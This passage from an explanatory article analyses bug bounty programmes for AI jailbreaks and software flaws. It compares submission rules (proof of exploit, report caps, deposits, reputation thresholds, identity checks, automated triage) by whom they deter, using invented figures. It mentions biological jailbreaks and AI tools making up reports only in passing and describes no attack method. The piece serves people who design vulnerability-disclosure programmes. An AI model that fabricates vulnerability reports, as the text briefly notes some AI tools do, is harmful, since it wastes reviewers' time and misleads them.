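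Oyama and colleagues chose the numbers to match examples in the earlier model and did not estimate them from data. No developer can look up its own triage burden and compare it with 0.21. In the worked case, attackers find most flaws first, which is probably too pessimistic. If the attackers' gain is lowered so that they find between 5 and 50 percent of flaws first, the break-even point falls to between 0.03 and 0.20. A developer with a burden of 0.2 would then break even or gain from the same rules that hurt it before.

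Researchers and attackers may also look for different flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite estimates from the research organisation RAND that the chance of two parties finding the same vulnerability is under 1 percent within 90 days, but about 40 percent over 14 years. If researchers and attackers seldom find the same flaws, losing researchers does less to help attackers. RAND's figures concern conventional software, and the overlap could be greater for jailbreaks because anyone with an account can try to break the same model.

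The model is still useful for showing which effects of a rule change can go unnoticed when the queue shrinks. A developer whose triage bill falls after the change knows only that it has saved money.

### Whom each rule keeps out

The model treats all rules as a single cost, but they deter different people. The table compares the main ones.

| Rule | Example | What it stops best | Capable newcomers it may exclude |
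|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a working attack | GitHub | Unchecked output from AI tools | Those who can't complete the attack safely or legally |
| Cap on reports | Immunefi | Bulk reports from one account | Those with several findings at once |
| Deposit | Cantina | Reports with little chance of success | Those with little cash or no suitable bank account |
| Reputation threshold | Node.js | Reports from unknown accounts | Everyone without a record on the platform |
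| Identity check | Bugcrowd | One person or company with many accounts | Those who need anonymity or live in an excluded country |
| Automated triage | A filter that rejects reports before a person reads them | Worthless reports of a familiar kind | Those whose reports look unusual |

#### Proof and caps

Requiring proof is fair to newcomers in principle because it tests the finding, not the person, but the requirement can go too far. GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked credentials, reported exposed private keys and had some reports closed without payment because reviewers wanted proof of exploitation, which would have required carrying out an attack. Proving a biological jailbreak raises a similar problem because the most convincing evidence is the dangerous answer. A developer could ask for the prompt and a redacted answer, then run the prompt itself.

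A modest cap on reports does little harm to someone with one good finding. The bounty platform Immunefi limits new accounts to one report every 24 hours until they earn their first payment. Bugcrowd's limit on open reports could be more restrictive, because a researcher who reaches it must wait for a review before submitting again. If the limit were three and each review took six weeks, the researcher could submit only 26 reports a year. People can also easily avoid caps by opening more accounts, unless the platform checks identities.

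#### Deposits

Cantina, another bounty platform, asks for a deposit with each report. It keeps the money if the report is spam and refunds it if the researcher made an honest mistake. Consider someone who sends reports in bulk, each with a 1 percent chance of earning $500. Each report is worth $5 on average, so sending it is profitable if it costs almost nothing to write. A $20 deposit turns that gain into an expected loss of about $15. A careful researcher with a 2 percent risk that reviewers will mistake a report for spam loses only 40 cents on average. (The figures are invented.)

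But researchers have to pay the deposit up front. Ten open reports would tie up $200, which some students and people in poorer countries don't have. To keep these people, a developer could waive the deposit on a first report.

#### Reputation and identity

Reputation thresholds are the hardest on newcomers. A biologist who finds a serious jailbreak may never have used HackerOne, so a rule like Node.js's would block the report before anyone read it. GitHub's rule is less strict and allows up to four initial submissions from researchers without enough "signal", HackerOne's score for a record of valid reports.

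Four attempts may not be enough. If each has a 15 percent chance of being valid, roughly curl's confirmation rate, there is a 48 percent chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.85^4 ≈ 0.48

About half of such newcomers would therefore use up their attempts without a valid report. Careful ones should do better, but those still learning what a programme accepts might not. Sherlock, another bounty platform, instead withholds payment from researchers until they reach a minimum number and share of valid reports, so newcomers can submit but work without pay at first.

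Identity checks can help against companies that use many accounts to train AI systems, because without them a banned company can simply open another account. They don't measure skill, so they don't stop an honest amateur from sending bad reports under their own name. Bugcrowd has kept its unpaid programmes open to unverified accounts, so people can still report anonymously if they give up the reward.

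#### Automated triage

Ideally, a filter would remove worthless reports without deterring anyone who sends good ones. Oyama and colleagues show that such a filter would be better than any rule that saves review time by reducing the number of researchers. In practice, a filter that wrongly rejects genuine reports also discourages participation, because researchers will consider the risk of rejection when deciding whether to search for vulnerabilities.

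In a hypothetical example with invented error rates, a programme receives 1,000 reports, of which 150 are valid. A filter discards 90 percent of the invalid reports and wrongly discards 5 percent of the valid ones. Reviewers then read about 228 reports instead of 1,000 but lose seven or eight real findings. That may be worthwhile if the lost findings are minor. But a filter trained on past reports may be most likely to reject new kinds of attack, which developers most need to hear about.

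Errors like these are hard to spot. Only about 1 percent of the discarded reports would be valid, so someone who checked 100 at random would expect to find about one. The mislabelled findings at curl also suggest caution about letting a language model decide what counts as a vulnerability, although those tools were searching for flaws, not reviewing reports.

Some AI flaws should be easier to check automatically than flaws in ordinary software. A developer can run a reported jailbreak 50 times on the affected model and measure how often it works before anyone reads the report. This would quickly filter out attacks that never work, including any an AI tool made up. An expert would still have to judge whether the model's answers were dangerous.
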